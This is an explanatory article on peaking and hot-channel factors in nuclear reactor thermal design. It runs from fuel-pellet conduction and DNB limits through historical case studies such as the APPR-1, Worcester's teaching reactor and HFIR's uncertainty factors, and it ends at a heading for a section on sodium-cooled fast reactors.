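# Peaking factors and hot-channel factors in nuclear reactor design

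## Why a core's average temperature does not protect its fuel

The core of a nuclear power reactor holds tens of thousands of thin fuel rods, with water or another coolant flowing between them. Some rods produce more heat than others because neutrons are denser around them and split more uranium atoms. Power also varies along the length of every rod, and manufactured rods and channels differ slightly from their design. Designers describe this unevenness with ratios. A peaking factor is the highest local value of a quantity, usually power, divided by its average over the core. A hot-channel factor is a multiplier that converts a nominal or average value for a coolant channel or fuel rod into a bound on the worst value. Usage varies, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Heat Generation* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, uses both names for the same peak-to-average ratio. Designers need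 these factors because fuel fails at its hottest point, while the models that predict a core's behaviour work with averages over rods, channels or blocks of fuel.

The average water temperature in a core is a poor guide to how close the fuel is to melting, because the centre of a pellet is much hotter than the water and the hottest pellet is much hotter than the typical one. Most power reactors are pressurized water reactors (PWRs), which hold their cooling water at such high pressure that it stays almost entirely liquid. For two PWR fuel designs in a table on file with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the water in the core averages about 597 °F (314 °C). The uranium dioxide in the rods melts at about 2,840 °C, according to the lecture notes for BYU's *Chemical Engineering 612 Introductory Nuclear Engineering*. The fuel's real margin to melting is far smaller than the 2,500 °C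 difference between these two temperatures.

### From the pellet to the water

A PWR fuel rod is a zirconium alloy tube, the cladding, about 9.5 mm across and containing a stack of uranium dioxide pellets. Pressurized helium fills the narrow gap between the pellets and the cladding. Fission releases heat throughout each pellet, and the heat conducts to the pellet's surface, crosses the gap, passes through the cladding and enters the water. Heat flows only from hotter to colder, so the temperature drops at each step, and the centre of a pellet can exceed 1,000 °C while the water a few millimetres away is near 300 °C.

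How steep the climb is depends on the linear heat rate, the power that a rod produces per unit of its length. For a solid cylinder that generates heat evenly, steady conduction gives a temperature rise from surface to centre of

ΔT = q′ / (4πk)

where q′ is the linear heat rate and k is the thermal conductivity of the fuel. The pellet's radius cancels out, which is one reason why engineers state fuel limits in kilowatts per foot or per metre.

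A worked example in the Department of Energy's chapter uses a 3,400-megawatt reactor with 193 fuel assemblies (square bundles of rods), each containing 264 rods 12 feet long. Dividing the power by the total length of rod gives an average of 5.56 kW/ft, or 18.2 kW/m. With a round value of 3 W/m·K for the conductivity of hot uranium dioxide, the formula puts the centre of an average pellet about 480 °C above its surface. Doubling the linear heat rate would double this rise if the conductivity stayed constant, but the actual rise more than doubles because uranium dioxide conducts less well as it heats up over most of this range.

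The other steps change with age. The cladding slowly creeps inward under water pressure and fission products make the pellets swell, so the gap between them narrows and the fuel runs cooler at the same power. Corrosion deposits on the outside of the cladding insulate it and raise the temperature again. Two rods at the same power can therefore have different temperatures.

### Two ways to lose the cladding

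The cladding is the first barrier that keeps fission products out of the coolant. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) describes two ways that overheating can damage it. If the local linear heat rate is high enough, the centre of the pellet melts and the pellet expands, which may stress the cladding until it fails. Cooling can also drop sharply at the outer surface of the rod, which overheats the cladding.

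*Notes on Two-Phase Flow, Boiling Heat Transfer, and Boiling Crises* (Buongiorno, 2010) explains the collapse in cooling with an electrically heated plate under a pool of water. As the current rises, the surface becomes slightly hotter than the boiling point, and bubbles form in microscopic pits, grow and break away. This process, called nucleate boiling, stirs the water and cools the plate very efficiently. At the critical heat flux (heat flux is heat per unit of surface area), the bubbles merge into a continuous film of steam. Steam conducts heat poorly, so the surface temperature jumps to more than 1,000 °C, which may destroy the plate. This transition is called departure from nucleate boiling (DNB). On a fuel rod, zirconium in the hot cladding can then react with the water and oxidize to a structurally weaker form.

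Measuring a fuel rod's surface temperature would give hardly any warning of departure from nucleate boiling (DNB), because the surface stays within a few degrees of the coolant as long as nucleate boiling lasts. For that reason, the designers in one plant safety report on file with the NRC did not use maximum surface temperature as a design basis and relied on preventing DNB.

The departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) is the critical heat flux that a formula predicts for the conditions at a given spot, divided by the actual heat flux there. The formula predicts that the steam film forms when this ratio falls to 1. Buongiorno gives a minimum DNBR above 1.3 as the design limit in the United States. The margin above 1 allows for scatter in the experiments behind the formula, among other things. The NRC states that there must be at least a 95 percent probability, at a 95 percent confidence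 level, that the hot rod does not experience DNB. Engineers call this kind of bound 95/95.

### One factor for a point, another for a channel

The hot spot is the place in the core with the highest linear heat rate. The hot channel is the coolant channel closest to a thermal limit, usually because the rods around it deliver the most heat for the water it carries. Each has its own factor. In its specifications for the AP1000, a Westinghouse PWR, the NRC defines the heat flux hot-channel factor, F_Q, as the maximum local linear power density of a fuel rod divided by the average, assuming nominal pellet and rod dimensions. The enthalpy rise hot-channel factor, F_ΔH, is the total power of the hottest rod divided by the total power of the average rod. (Enthalpy is the heat content of the coolant, and the enthalpy rise is what the water gains on its way up.) If q′(i, z) is the linear heat rate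 of rod i at height z, then

F_Q = [maximum of q′(i, z) over all rods and heights] / [average of q′]

F_ΔH = [maximum over rods of ∫ q′(i, z) dz] / [average over rods of ∫ q′(i, z) dz]

The Department of Energy's example continues with an F_Q of 1.83. The hottest point then produces 1.83 × 5.56 = 10.18 kW/ft, and by the formula, the centre of the pellet there is nearly 900 °C hotter than its surface.

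A limit on F_Q is not sufficient alone, and the reference article *Heat Flux Hot Channel Factor* gives the standard argument. If F_Q were the only limit, a rod could run right at the limit over its whole height without exceeding it at any point. The water in that channel would gather heat all the way up, and because warmer water has a lower critical heat flux, DNB would become more likely near the top. Suppose two rods both peak at 2.4 times the average. If the power of one follows a cosine from bottom to top, with a peak 1.57 times its own mean, its total power is 1.53 times that of the average rod. If the other has uniform power along its height, its total is 2.4 times that of the average rod. Both rods have the same F_Q, but the second heats its water 57 percent more.

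The loss of critical heat flux is large. Buongiorno uses a correlation of 1968 by Tong, in which the critical heat flux at a given pressure and flow is proportional to

1.76 − 7.433x + 12.222x²

For liquid water below boiling, x is negative, and its magnitude is the heat the water still needs to reach boiling as a fraction of the heat that would evaporate it. The expression equals 3.74 at x = −0.20 but only 2.16 at x = −0.05, so the same rod surface tolerates 42 percent less heat when the water is closer to boiling.

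Nor does the water have much room to warm up. In the filed table of PWR data, water enters the core of one design at 563.8 °F and gains 63.6 °F on average, at a pressure where it boils at about 653 °F. With a constant specific heat, a channel that received 1.4 times the average heat at the average flow would reach the boiling point at its outlet. (The specific heat of water rises near boiling, so the true multiple is somewhat higher.)

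Each total factor is in turn a product:

total factor = nuclear factor × engineering factor

The nuclear factor comes from the uneven distribution of fission power, which physicists can calculate and operators can map. The engineering factor comes from manufacturing tolerances and departures from nominal coolant flow. The U.S. Department of Energy illustrates the engineering factor with a channel of the minimum acceptable width next to a fuel plate with the maximum acceptable fuel loading. That channel holds less water than the average one and receives more heat. This hypothetical channel sets the limit whether or not one like it exists in the core. LeTourneau and Grimble (1956), in *Engineering Hot Channel Factors for Nuclear Reactor Design*, estimated how each deviation affects the enthalpy rise, the temperature difference across the film of water at the surface, and the maximum heat flux.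 The multiplier for one source of deviation is called a subfactor, and designers combine subfactors by multiplying them or by statistical methods. The NRC defines F_Q using nominal dimensions, so the value operators measure excludes the engineering factor, which is applied as a separate multiplier.

### The bare cylinder

A textbook core shows how large the nuclear factor can get. Ragheb (2020), in *Multidimensional Reactor Systems in Diffusion Theory*, solves the neutron diffusion equation for a uniform cylinder with nothing around it to reflect escaping neutrons. The neutron flux, and with it the power, is

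φ(r, z) = φ_max · J₀(2.405 r/R) · cos(πz/H)

Here R is the radius, H the height, and z the distance from mid-height. J₀ is a Bessel function, a curve that falls from 1 on the axis to 0 at the edge of the core. (Strictly, the flux reaches zero a little outside the edge. For a large core the difference is small.)

The average of the cosine from bottom to top is 2/π, or 0.637, so the axial peak-to-average ratio is π/2 = 1.57. In the radial direction, each ring counts in proportion to its area, so the average of J₀ over the circle is 2J₁(2.405)/2.405 = 0.432, where J₁ is the next Bessel function after J₀. The radial ratio is the inverse, 2.32. The overall ratio is the product, 1.57 × 2.32 = 3.64, which Ragheb rounds to 1.15π. A cube has a higher ratio, (π/2)³ = 3.88.

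With this shape, the 3,400-megawatt reactor would still average 5.56 kW/ft, the same as the core that peaks at 10.18 kW/ft, but it would produce 20.2 kW/ft at the centre. The conduction formula gives a rise of about 1,760 °C inside the pellet alone. Adding the water temperature and the temperature rises across the gap and cladding leaves a few hundred degrees at best before the fuel melts. The limit on F_Q in the AP1000 is normally about 2.60. The bare cylinder exceeds it by 40 percent and would have to run at about 71 percent of full power to comply.

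Power reactors have a flatter profile than this because designers use reflectors, control rods, and a careful arrangement of fresh and used fuel. Heat also reduces the fission rate in the hottest regions to some extent. But the flattening holds only for a particular arrangement. A control rod out of line with its group can raise the peak again, so the NRC's specifications limit rod positions as well as the factors themselves.

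### What each model averages away

Designers have to compute the peak in a real core, but fully calculating every rod and every neutron direction takes too long for routine work. Instead, they use a chain of models, each finer than the one before in some respect.

| Model | Smallest thing it resolves | What it averages away |
|---|---|---|
| Whole core | A block of fuel, such as an assembly or a quarter of one, in slices of height | Differences between the rods in the block |
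| Assembly | Each rod in a two-dimensional cross-section | The real neighbouring assemblies; changes with height |
| Rod | The power of each rod at each height | Variation across and around the rod |
| Subchannel | The water between neighbouring rods, in steps of height | The difference between water at the rod's surface and water in midstream |
| Pellet | Rings of fuel from centre to edge | Cracks, chips and off-centre pellets |

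The calculation chain took its present form at the end of the 1980s, according to *Assembly Rehomogenization Methods for Reactor Analysis* (Dall'Osso, 2025). Analysts first simulate a single assembly in fine detail, with boundaries that reflect every neutron, as though identical assemblies surrounded it. They average the results into one set of properties for the whole assembly, and repeat this for many operating conditions to fill a table. A core model then treats each assembly as a uniform block, or a few such blocks, and looks up its properties in the table. To recover the power of single rods, a program multiplies the smooth power distribution from the core model by the rod-to-rod pattern from the assembly calculation.

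This works when an assembly's neighbours resemble it. Next to an assembly of very different design, or at the edge of the core, the real pattern differs from the one in the table. Early comparisons with fine reference calculations showed large discrepancies. Correction terms at the boundaries between blocks removed much of the error, and Dall'Osso reviews many later methods for the part that depends on the neighbours. Finer models are also being developed. Nguyen and Kim (2018) extended core calculations that follow every rod by dividing a fuel rod into 40 pieces to reconstruct the power inside it.

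A subchannel model calculates one temperature for all the water at a given height in a channel. Buongiorno notes that water at the wall can boil while this bulk temperature is still below the boiling point. PWR designers allow this boiling, and they need a correlation like Tong's because the change from bubbles to a steam film happens at a scale too small for the channel average to show.

Measurements of a core's power distribution are also coarse. The benchmark published by the MIT Computational Reactor Physics Group (2024) includes flux maps, which are measurements of the power distribution made with detectors inside the core. The detectors were in 58 of the 193 assemblies in a commercial PWR, and analysts infer the power in the rest. The NRC says F_ΔH is not directly measurable from such maps, so a program calculates it from the detector data. Operators then multiply the result by an allowance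 for measurement uncertainty before comparing it with the limit.

### The gaps that a factor has to cover

A real core differs from this chain of models for several reasons. Calculation error is a wrong value for something the model represents, such as the power of an assembly. It may be a bias, with the same sign and size everywhere, which does not shrink when designers average over many rods. Manufacturing scatter is the difference between a part as drawn and as built. Much of it is random error, which varies from part to part, so designers can measure its spread from inspection records and combine it statistically with other random errors.

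Sub-resolution error is the difference between the average over a model's cell and the true values within it. It remains even when the average is exactly right and every part matches its drawing. In the extreme case of a bare cylindrical core treated as one cell, the power at the centre is 3.64 times the average, even if the model calculates that average perfectly. Diffusion theory gives this factor because it gives the power shape inside the cell, but the shape is often less certain. In *Evaluation and Selection of Hot Channel (Peaking) Factors for Research Reactor Applications*, Woodruff names two important sources of lost safety margin in research reactors: uncertainty in the heat transfer coefficient and uneven distribution of the fuel material. Woodruff suggests that more information about the fuel distribution could reduce the uncertainty, and with it the margin that designers have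 to set aside.

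## Plate fuel: the Army's APPR-1 and a university reactor

To calculate an engineering factor, the designer takes the nominal size and tolerance of each part of a fuel element from its drawing, then works out how much hotter the water or the fuel would get if the part came out at the edge of that tolerance. In October 1956, LeTourneau and Grimble described how to do this for reactors with parallel coolant channels, using flat fuel plates with rectangular channels between them as examples. Plates are the easiest case to follow because the size of a channel depends mainly on the gap between two plates.

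The following May, an engineer at Alco Products in Schenectady, New York, did the same exercise for a real reactor, the Army Package Power Reactor (APPR-1). Brondel's *APPR-1 Hot Channel Factors Re-evaluation on the Basis of Manufacturing Experience* (1957) recalculated the factors from the deviations found in the reactor's finished fuel. The APPR-1, at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, was the prototype of a small power plant that the Army could ship in pieces to remote bases. Alco Products' *APPR-1* (1957), a set of conference papers by the reactor's designers, gives the main data. The core produced 10 megawatts of heat and warmed its water from 431 °F to 450 °F at a pressure of 1,200 psi. It had 45 fuel elements, of which 38 stayed in place and seven moved with the control rods. A fixed element was a stack of 18 plates. Each plate had a 0.020-inch layer of uranium dioxide dispersed in stainless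 steel, called the meat, with 0.005 inch of steel cladding on either side. Water flowed through 0.133-inch gaps between the plates.

The contract ruled out any boiling in steady operation at full power. This is a stricter rule than avoiding departure from nucleate boiling (DNB), since even harmless bubbles would break it. Water at the APPR-1's pressure boils at 567 °F, so every point on every plate had to stay cooler than that. The surface temperature at a point is the sum of three terms:

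surface temperature = inlet temperature + rise in the water's temperature + difference across the film

The film is the thin, slow-moving layer of water next to the plate, and it resists the flow of heat. Brondel multiplied the second and third terms by one factor each. The average hot-channel factor is the highest possible rise in the water's temperature divided by the nominal rise. The local hot-channel factor is the highest possible temperature difference across the film divided by the nominal difference. The average factor can apply along the whole length of a channel, but the local factor can apply at only a few points.

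### A plate that bows by three thousandths of an inch

Side plates hold the edges of the fuel plates accurately in position, but a plate can bow in the middle and narrow the channel next to it. In the finished elements, the gap at the centre of a channel, averaged over the channel's length, was up to 0.003 inch too small. Brondel turned this number into a subfactor in three steps.

The first step is to calculate the flow area. Let d be the nominal gap and a the bow at the centre. A bowed plate narrows the gap less near its edges than at its centre, and Brondel estimated the average loss across the full width as two thirds of the central bow. This reduces the effective gap from d to d − 2a/3, and the flow area in the same proportion.

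All the channels in an element connect the same two pools of water, one below the core and one above, so the pressure drop is the same across each. In turbulent flow, the pressure drop is proportional to V²/D, where V is the water's speed and D is the hydraulic diameter, a measure of a channel's size that is proportional to the gap when the channel is wide and thin. So V is proportional to the square root of the gap. The narrow channel therefore holds less water, and that water also moves more slowly.

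The last step is the temperature. The plates deliver the same heat to less water, so the rise is inversely proportional to area times speed:

F = [d / (d − 2a/3)] × [d / (d − 2a/3)]^(1/2) = [d / (d − 2a/3)]^(3/2)

With d = 0.133 inch and a = 0.003 inch, this is (0.133/0.131)^(3/2) = 1.0230. Water in a gap that is effectively 1.5 percent too narrow heats up 2.3 percent more than it would in a gap of the nominal width.

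Brondel's derivation treats the friction factor as constant. Forty years later, Woodruff let it increase slightly as the water slows, which changes the exponent from 3/2 to about 5/3. With the new exponent, the result for the APPR-1 would be 1.0256, so the simplification matters little when the deviation is this small.

The local spacing subfactor accounts for the opposite error, a gap that is too wide. Water slows down there and removes heat from the plate less effectively. Brondel assumed that one channel could be too narrow on average, by the full 0.003 inch, and also too wide at one point, by 0.007 inch, the largest local excess found. The whole channel then receives less water, and the water is slowest at the wide point. This approach, which Brondel called very conservative, gives a local subfactor of 1.0558.

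### Six subfactors and their products

The other subfactors come from the same kind of reasoning.

| Source of deviation | Largest deviation considered | Local | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate spacing | 0.003 in too narrow on average, 0.007 in too wide at a point | 1.0558 | 1.0230 |
| Uranium content | 1.0% too high at a point, 0.5% on average | 1.0100 | 1.0050 |
| Meat thickness | 0.0013 in too thick at a point, 0.0008 in on average | 1.0650 | 1.0400 |
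| Cladding thickness | 0.0004 in either way at a point, 0.0002 in or less on average | 1.0051 | 1.0026 |
| Flux peak at the water gap | 25% above the average across the plate | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Orifice size | 4% too little flow | 1.0332 | 1.0417 |
| Product | | 1.4742 | 1.1167 |

A plate with 1 percent more uranium at some point produces 1 percent more heat there, so the factors for uranium content and meat thickness are simple proportions. Cladding thickness required a longer calculation. If the cladding is thinner on one side of a plate, more than half of the heat leaves through that side. To find out how much more, Brondel solved the heat conduction equation inside the meat and located the plane of highest temperature, from which heat flows outward in both directions. Slightly thinner cladding hardly changes the split because, by Brondel's figures, the water film resists heat flow about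 twelve times as much as the cladding does.

The orifices were holes in a plate beneath the core, sized to send more water to the hotter elements. The planned water speeds ranged from about 2.5 feet per second in the outermost elements to nearly 6 near the centre. Alco Products determined the hole sizes by testing a full-scale model of the reactor with air in place of water. This took three trial plates and a final round of small corrections. Brondel allowed 4 percent for errors in those measurements and for rounding the holes to the nearest 1/64 inch. Water that flows at 96 percent of the intended rate warms by 1/0.96 = 1.0417 times the intended amount. The heat transfer coefficient is the rate of heat flow per unit of surface per degree of temperature difference between the surface and the water. It is proportional to speed to the power 0.8, so the local subfactor is 1.0417^0.8 = 1.0332.

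Most of the local factor comes from the flux peak at the water gap. Water between the fuel elements slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium, so the edges of a plate next to that water produce more heat than its middle. Alco's physicists measured the neutron flux with the core at almost zero power and found that it followed a parabola across the width of the meat, rising to 1.28 times its average at the edge. Brondel lowered this to 1.25 because a steel frame without fuel surrounds the meat, and some of the heat made at the edge flows sideways into the frame instead of straight out into the water. The average subfactor stayed at 1.00 because turbulence mixes the water across the width of the channel.

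The five local subfactors other than the flux peak multiply to only 1.18. Unlike the other entries in the table, the peak properly belongs in the nuclear factor. It occurs in every plate, and tighter manufacturing tolerances would not reduce it.

Water caused a much larger peak inside the control rods. Each rod had a neutron absorber in its upper half, fuel in its lower half, and a pocket of water between them. At the tips of the fuel plates below this pocket, the flux was about four times the core average. Alco's engineers fitted small combs of a neutron-absorbing alloy between the tips of the plates, which reduced the peak to about three times the average. *SM-2 Flexible Critical Experiments* describes a later Army core in which the ratio of maximum to average power at the same kind of place reached 7.28 without such combs, twice the ratio for the bare cylinder.

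Alco calculated the surface temperatures in the APPR-1 as though every identifiable hot-channel factor were at its worst at the same point and time. It aimed for a peak of 550 °F at the fuel tips of the central control rod, 17 degrees below boiling. The engineers accepted this thin margin partly because the combs also held the plate tips at a more accurate spacing than elsewhere, so the core-wide factors were larger than necessary there.

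The maximum possible surface temperatures of the fixed elements in the completed core ranged from 523 °F to 551 °F, although the plan was for them to be nearly equal. The designers had applied the flux at each element's centre line to the whole element, even though the side facing the middle of the core is hotter. They expected the difference to be small, but later analysis showed that it was significant for the eight outermost corner elements. This error came from a simplification in the calculation, not from tolerances, and none of the six subfactors covered it. It was acceptable in the APPR-1 because the highest temperature was still 16 °F below boiling.

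The no-boiling rule did not last. The Army renamed the reactor SM-1, and Alco's *Thermal Analysis of SM-1 Core III* required a departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) of at least 1.5 for a later core. Alco's analysts noted local boiling in the hot channels at the power that would trigger an automatic shutdown, but still judged the core safe from burnout.

### The case against multiplying

By 1960, designers routinely multiplied all the subfactors together. Rude and Nelson (1960), in *Statistical Analysis of Hot Channel Factors*, proposed statistical methods as a more exact way to combine them. Multiplying assumes that all the deviations reach their limits at the same point, which rarely happens. Suppose each of five independent deviations has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching its limit at a given point. The chance that all five do so is 1 in 10 billion. A designer who multiplies all five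 subfactors therefore limits the reactor's power to protect against a channel that will almost certainly never exist.

The usual alternative is the root-sum-square rule. Write each subfactor as f = 1 + δ, where δ is the fractional deviation. When the deviations are small, the product is close to 1 plus their sum. But if they are independent and random, their variances add, and not the deviations themselves. If every δ is the same number of standard deviations from its mean, the combined deviation at that same number of standard deviations is the square root of the sum of the squares:

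F = 1 + √[(f₁ − 1)² + (f₂ − 1)² + …]

The rule gives 1.09 for the five tolerance subfactors in Brondel's local column, while multiplying them gives 1.18. The flux peak of 1.25 occurs in every plate, so it has to stay outside the square root. Multiplying by it gives a total of 1.37 instead of 1.47. Engineers at the Italian company FIAT reported a bigger gap in *A New Approach on Engineering Hot Channel and Hot Spot Statistical Analysis*. They concluded that their statistical corrections were generally about ten times smaller than the conservative ones, except for some variables with nonlinear effects.

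Judge and Bohl (1967), in *Effective Hot-Channel Factors for “Flat” Power Reactors*, pointed out a weakness in the statistical rule. A designer usually calculates the chance that a single hottest channel stays within the limit. If N channels are equally close to the limit, the chance that all of them stay within it is the single-channel chance raised to the power N, so a 99.9 percent chance for one channel becomes 90.5 percent for a hundred. Judge and Bohl noted that thermal analyses usually took no account of this. It matters most in a core with a flat power distribution, because the flattening that lowers the peak also brings more channels up to it.

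One way around this is to add up the risk over the whole core. At the U.S. government's Savannah River reactors, Hamm and McAllister (1983), in *Uncertainties Affecting BOSFN for the Mark 15 Assembly*, listed 22 independent sources of uncertainty, three of them negligible for this fuel. They gave most of the others a probability distribution, and a computer code combined them into the probability that a given patch of fuel surface would lose its cooling. The reactor's risk was the sum, over every patch in the core, of that probability times the power produced at the patch, so it increased with the number of marginal channels.

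Their report also compares a worst-case calculation with measurements. The Savannah River fuel sat in concentric columns, which could shift sideways and pinch the coolant on one side. The calculation assumed that a column was off centre by the maximum amount along its whole length. When Savannah River's engineers irradiated three assemblies fitted with thermocouples in 1973, the hottest part of a channel warmed at most 11 percent more than the channel's average. The calculated factors were 30 to 50 percent higher than the measured ones. Hamm and McAllister attributed the difference to effects the calculation left out: the top of each column was held in the centre, friction kept the pieces of fuel from moving, and water leaked between the pinched and open sides.

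### Ten kilowatts at Worcester

Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts had a 10-kilowatt teaching reactor, with a thousandth of the APPR-1's power. It stood in an open pool and had no coolant pump, since the warm water between the plates rose by itself. In 1997 Woodruff, at Argonne National Laboratory, used it to demonstrate a general method for determining hot-channel factors. Safety documents for research reactors at the time contained a wide variety of these factors, often with little justification.

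Woodruff divides the engineering factor into three. F_q applies to the heat flux, F_b to the water's temperature rise, and F_h to the temperature difference across the film when the heat transfer coefficient is lower than expected. Together, F_q and F_h serve the same purpose as Brondel's local factor. Each tolerance or uncertainty contributes to one or more of the three.

| Uncertainty | F_q | F_b | F_h |
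|---|---|---|---|
| Meat too thick | 1.07 | – | – |
| Too much uranium-235 in a plate | 1.02 | 1.02 | – |
| Uranium-235 unevenly spread (homogeneity) | 1.20 | 1.10 | – |
| Channel too narrow | – | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Error in the measured power | 1.05 | 1.05 | – |
| Error in the computed power distribution | 1.10 | 1.10 | – |
| Too little water flowing | – | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Error in the heat transfer coefficient | – | – | 1.20 |
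| All multiplied | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| Combined statistically | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Some of these numbers follow from the specification of the fuel, a University of Michigan design that Worcester proposed to use. Each plate had to contain 9.28 grams of uranium-235, plus or minus 0.18 gram, or 2 percent. Its thickness could vary by 0.002 inch, and Woodruff assigned all of that to the 0.030-inch meat, which gives 7 percent. Other entries are assumptions. No data existed on the uncertainty of the power or the flow, so Woodruff used 5 and 10 percent, respectively. The drawings allowed a channel to be about 6 percent too narrow, but Woodruff assumed 10 percent. Brondel's kind of formula fails without a pump, because the heat itself drives the flow, so the two spacing subfactors came from a computer code.

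The heat transfer coefficient is handled separately in the last row. Experiments scatter by about 20 percent around the standard formulas, and Woodruff treats this scatter as a bias that multiplies the rest. F_h therefore falls only from 1.50 to 1.41, while the other two factors fall much further.

Woodruff then calculated the power at which the first bubbles would form on the hottest plate. It was 818 kW without any factors, 442 kW with the factors combined statistically, and 301 kW with all of them multiplied together. The power drops this much because F_q and F_h both act on the film, so the temperature difference across the film grows by a factor of 1.24 × 1.41 = 1.75 in the statistical case and 1.51 × 1.50 = 2.27 in the multiplied case.

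For Worcester, the choice of rule had no practical effect, since even 301 kW is thirty times the power at which the reactor ran. It matters more at Egypt's second research reactor, a 22 MW pool reactor with pumped cooling. *Hot channel factors evaluation for thermalhydraulic analysis of MTR reactors* (Khalil, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2004) compares three rules for that reactor. Boiling would begin at 29.7 MW with all the factors multiplied and at 38.5 MW with all of them under the square root. The rule they preferred gave 32.78 MW. It put manufacturing tolerances under the root and multiplied the errors that affect all channels alike, such as those in the formulas and in the measured power. With no factors, the ratio they calculated corresponds to nearly 50 MW.

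The Egyptian reactor's margin above its normal power ranges from 35 percent under the strictest rule to 75 percent under the loosest, although the fuel, the water and the list of uncertainties are identical. For each subfactor, Khalil and colleagues multiplied the deviation by the sensitivity of the result to it. For example, a channel 1 percent too narrow increases the water's temperature rise by 1.71 percent and the film temperature difference by 0.37 percent. They noted that these sensitivities are the same for any reactor of this type, so only the deviations have to come from the particular plant.

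### Inside a spot of 0.08 inch

At Worcester the largest subfactor under the square root is the 1.20 for fuel homogeneity, meaning how evenly the uranium is spread through the plate. If it were 1, F_q would fall from 1.24 to 1.13. The 1.20 also has the weakest basis of any number in the table.

Manufacturers check homogeneity by passing X-rays through a finished plate. Uranium absorbs X-rays strongly, so a detector on the far side can be calibrated to measure the density of the fuel. Under the Michigan specification, the detector measures spots through a round aperture 0.08 inch (2 mm) in diameter, and the density of each spot must be within 20 percent of the plate's average, or 30 percent near the ends of the fuel. The wording also appears to allow a denser spot if the average of that spot and four points around it, at the corners of a half-inch square, deviates by less than 20 percent.

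The reading is an average over the spot, so it cannot detect uneven uranium within the spot, which is a sub-resolution error. If all the uranium in a spot sat in one half of its area, that half would produce twice the normal heat, but the detector would still read a normal density. The tolerance is also meaningless without the aperture, because the same plate would show larger variations when measured through a smaller opening. Judging whether 20 percent in 0.08 inch was a good choice would require the original argument for that pair of numbers, and Woodruff writes that the reasoning "seems to have been lost over the years."

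A physical argument has taken the place of the missing measurement. A small clump of uranium does not send all of its heat straight out to the water above it. Some of the heat spreads sideways through the metal into cooler surroundings, so the heat flux at the surface is smoother than the fuel beneath it. For a thin plate with water on both sides, the distance over which this works is roughly

L = √(kt / 2h)

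where k is the conductivity of the plate, t its thickness and h the heat transfer coefficient of the water film. Variations in the fuel over distances much shorter than L barely show at the surface, while variations over much longer distances show almost in full. With Brondel's values for the APPR-1's steel plates, L is about 0.03 inch, which is comparable to the 0.020 inch that he allowed for heat escaping at the edge of the meat. Aluminium conducts several times better than stainless steel, so in the aluminium plates of most research reactors the heat spreads further.

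The argument is weaker for low-enriched fuel. Many research reactors have converted from highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, to fuel with a much smaller share of uranium-235. To keep enough uranium-235 in the same plate, the manufacturer has to pack in far more uranium in total, which leaves less aluminium between the fuel particles to carry heat away. The conductivity k falls, L shrinks with the square root of k, and clumps that were harmless in highly enriched fuel start to affect the surface. Woodruff concluded that more work was needed to relate the density in the aperture to the real unevenness in the meat. He still considered the X-ray check adequate for accepting or rejecting plates, and he believed 20 percent was a conservative allowance for the heat flux, though no measurement of variation inside the spot supports that belief.

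X-ray scans may also overstate the unevenness because thicker meat absorbs more X-rays and looks like denser fuel. The homogeneity subfactor may therefore include some of the variation that the thickness subfactor already covers.

Some analysts do not rely on sideways conduction. The neutron calculations in Feldman's *Implementation of the Flow Instability Model for the University of Missouri Reactor* (2011) divided the width of each curved fuel plate into nine vertical strips. In his example, power in the hottest strips of two neighbouring plates was 7 and 12 percent above their plates' averages. Feldman raised the power of each entire plate by its own percentage, ignored heat conduction between strips and mixing in the water, and assumed that the hottest strips faced each other across the channel. He then added separate factors for manufacturing tolerances. This method bounds the effect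 of power variation between strips but not within a strip, so small clumps need a separate allowance.

### Sorting 26 factors at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has the same problem with the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR), a more demanding research reactor that runs on highly enriched plate fuel. Its safety calculations use 26 uncertainty factors, numbered U1 to U26, most of which date from the 1960s. *High Flux Isotope Reactor Uncertainty Factors* (Popov and Hizoum, 2024), written as the laboratory prepared to convert the reactor to low-enriched fuel, sorts them into three groups. Sixteen concern the geometry and manufacture of the fuel, three the reactor's operating conditions and seven the formulas for heat transfer and flow. The code applies them all together, as deterministic worst cases. The review was prompted by a suspicion that this approach is too conservative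 and limits the reactor's performance.

The aperture problem appears here as factors U18 and U19, for local clumps of uranium on either side of a plate. The inspection spot at HFIR is 5/64 inch (0.078 inch) across, practically the same as Michigan's. Popov and Hizoum note that this is the diameter of the X-ray beam in the inspection device, and they give no thermal argument for it. The original specification allowed 30 percent too much uranium in a spot, so the factor was 1.3. The current specification allows 27 percent, so the factor is 1.27.

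The proposed low-enriched fuel, a uranium silicide in aluminium, is denser and conducts heat less well, but its calculated clumping factor is lower. Hizoum and a colleague calculated 1.12, down from 1.27. Popov and Hizoum attribute the drop to the limited amount of extra silicide that would fit into a spot of the present size. They say both clumping factors still need re-evaluation for the new fuel, whose specification was unfinished in 2024.

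Several other factors also have little documented support. The allowance for error in the friction formula is 1.05, and the 1967 analysis that introduced it gives no basis for the number. Experiments on thin rectangular channels agreed with the standard friction chart only to within 15 percent. Six factors, U13 to U17 and U26, equal 1.0 and so do not affect the calculation. The original analysts set U13, which covers the thickening of plates under radiation, to 1.0 because they had too few experiments to estimate the uncertainty. A reader of the input file could easily mistake this value for a finding that the effect is negligible.

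Some of the factors also overlap. U4 and U5 cover plates with too much or too little uranium overall, U18 and U19 cover clumps, and U24 covers a streak of dense fuel along the length of a plate. All five account for unevenly distributed uranium, and the code may count its effect more than once. The code is also one-dimensional and applies the factors directly to the heat entering the water, without modeling conduction inside the plate or turbulent mixing across the channel. Oak Ridge now has detailed flow simulations that could show how quickly a hot streak mixes into the surrounding water, and Popov and Hizoum suggest using them to check U24, which is now 1.12.

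They propose next to find the range and statistical distribution of each factor, remove duplicates, confirm that the code applies each one correctly and rank them by their effect on each safety limit. Oak Ridge could combine the factors statistically only after these steps. The review may raise some factors and lower others. U10 and U11, both 1.10, describe how far a plate bends under differences in pressure and temperature. Analyses of a recent event at HFIR showed that a loose plate can severely distort the channels around it, and Popov and Hizoum want both factors to account for the probability of that happening.

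## Sodium-cooled fast reactors: Fermi 1 and Clinch River

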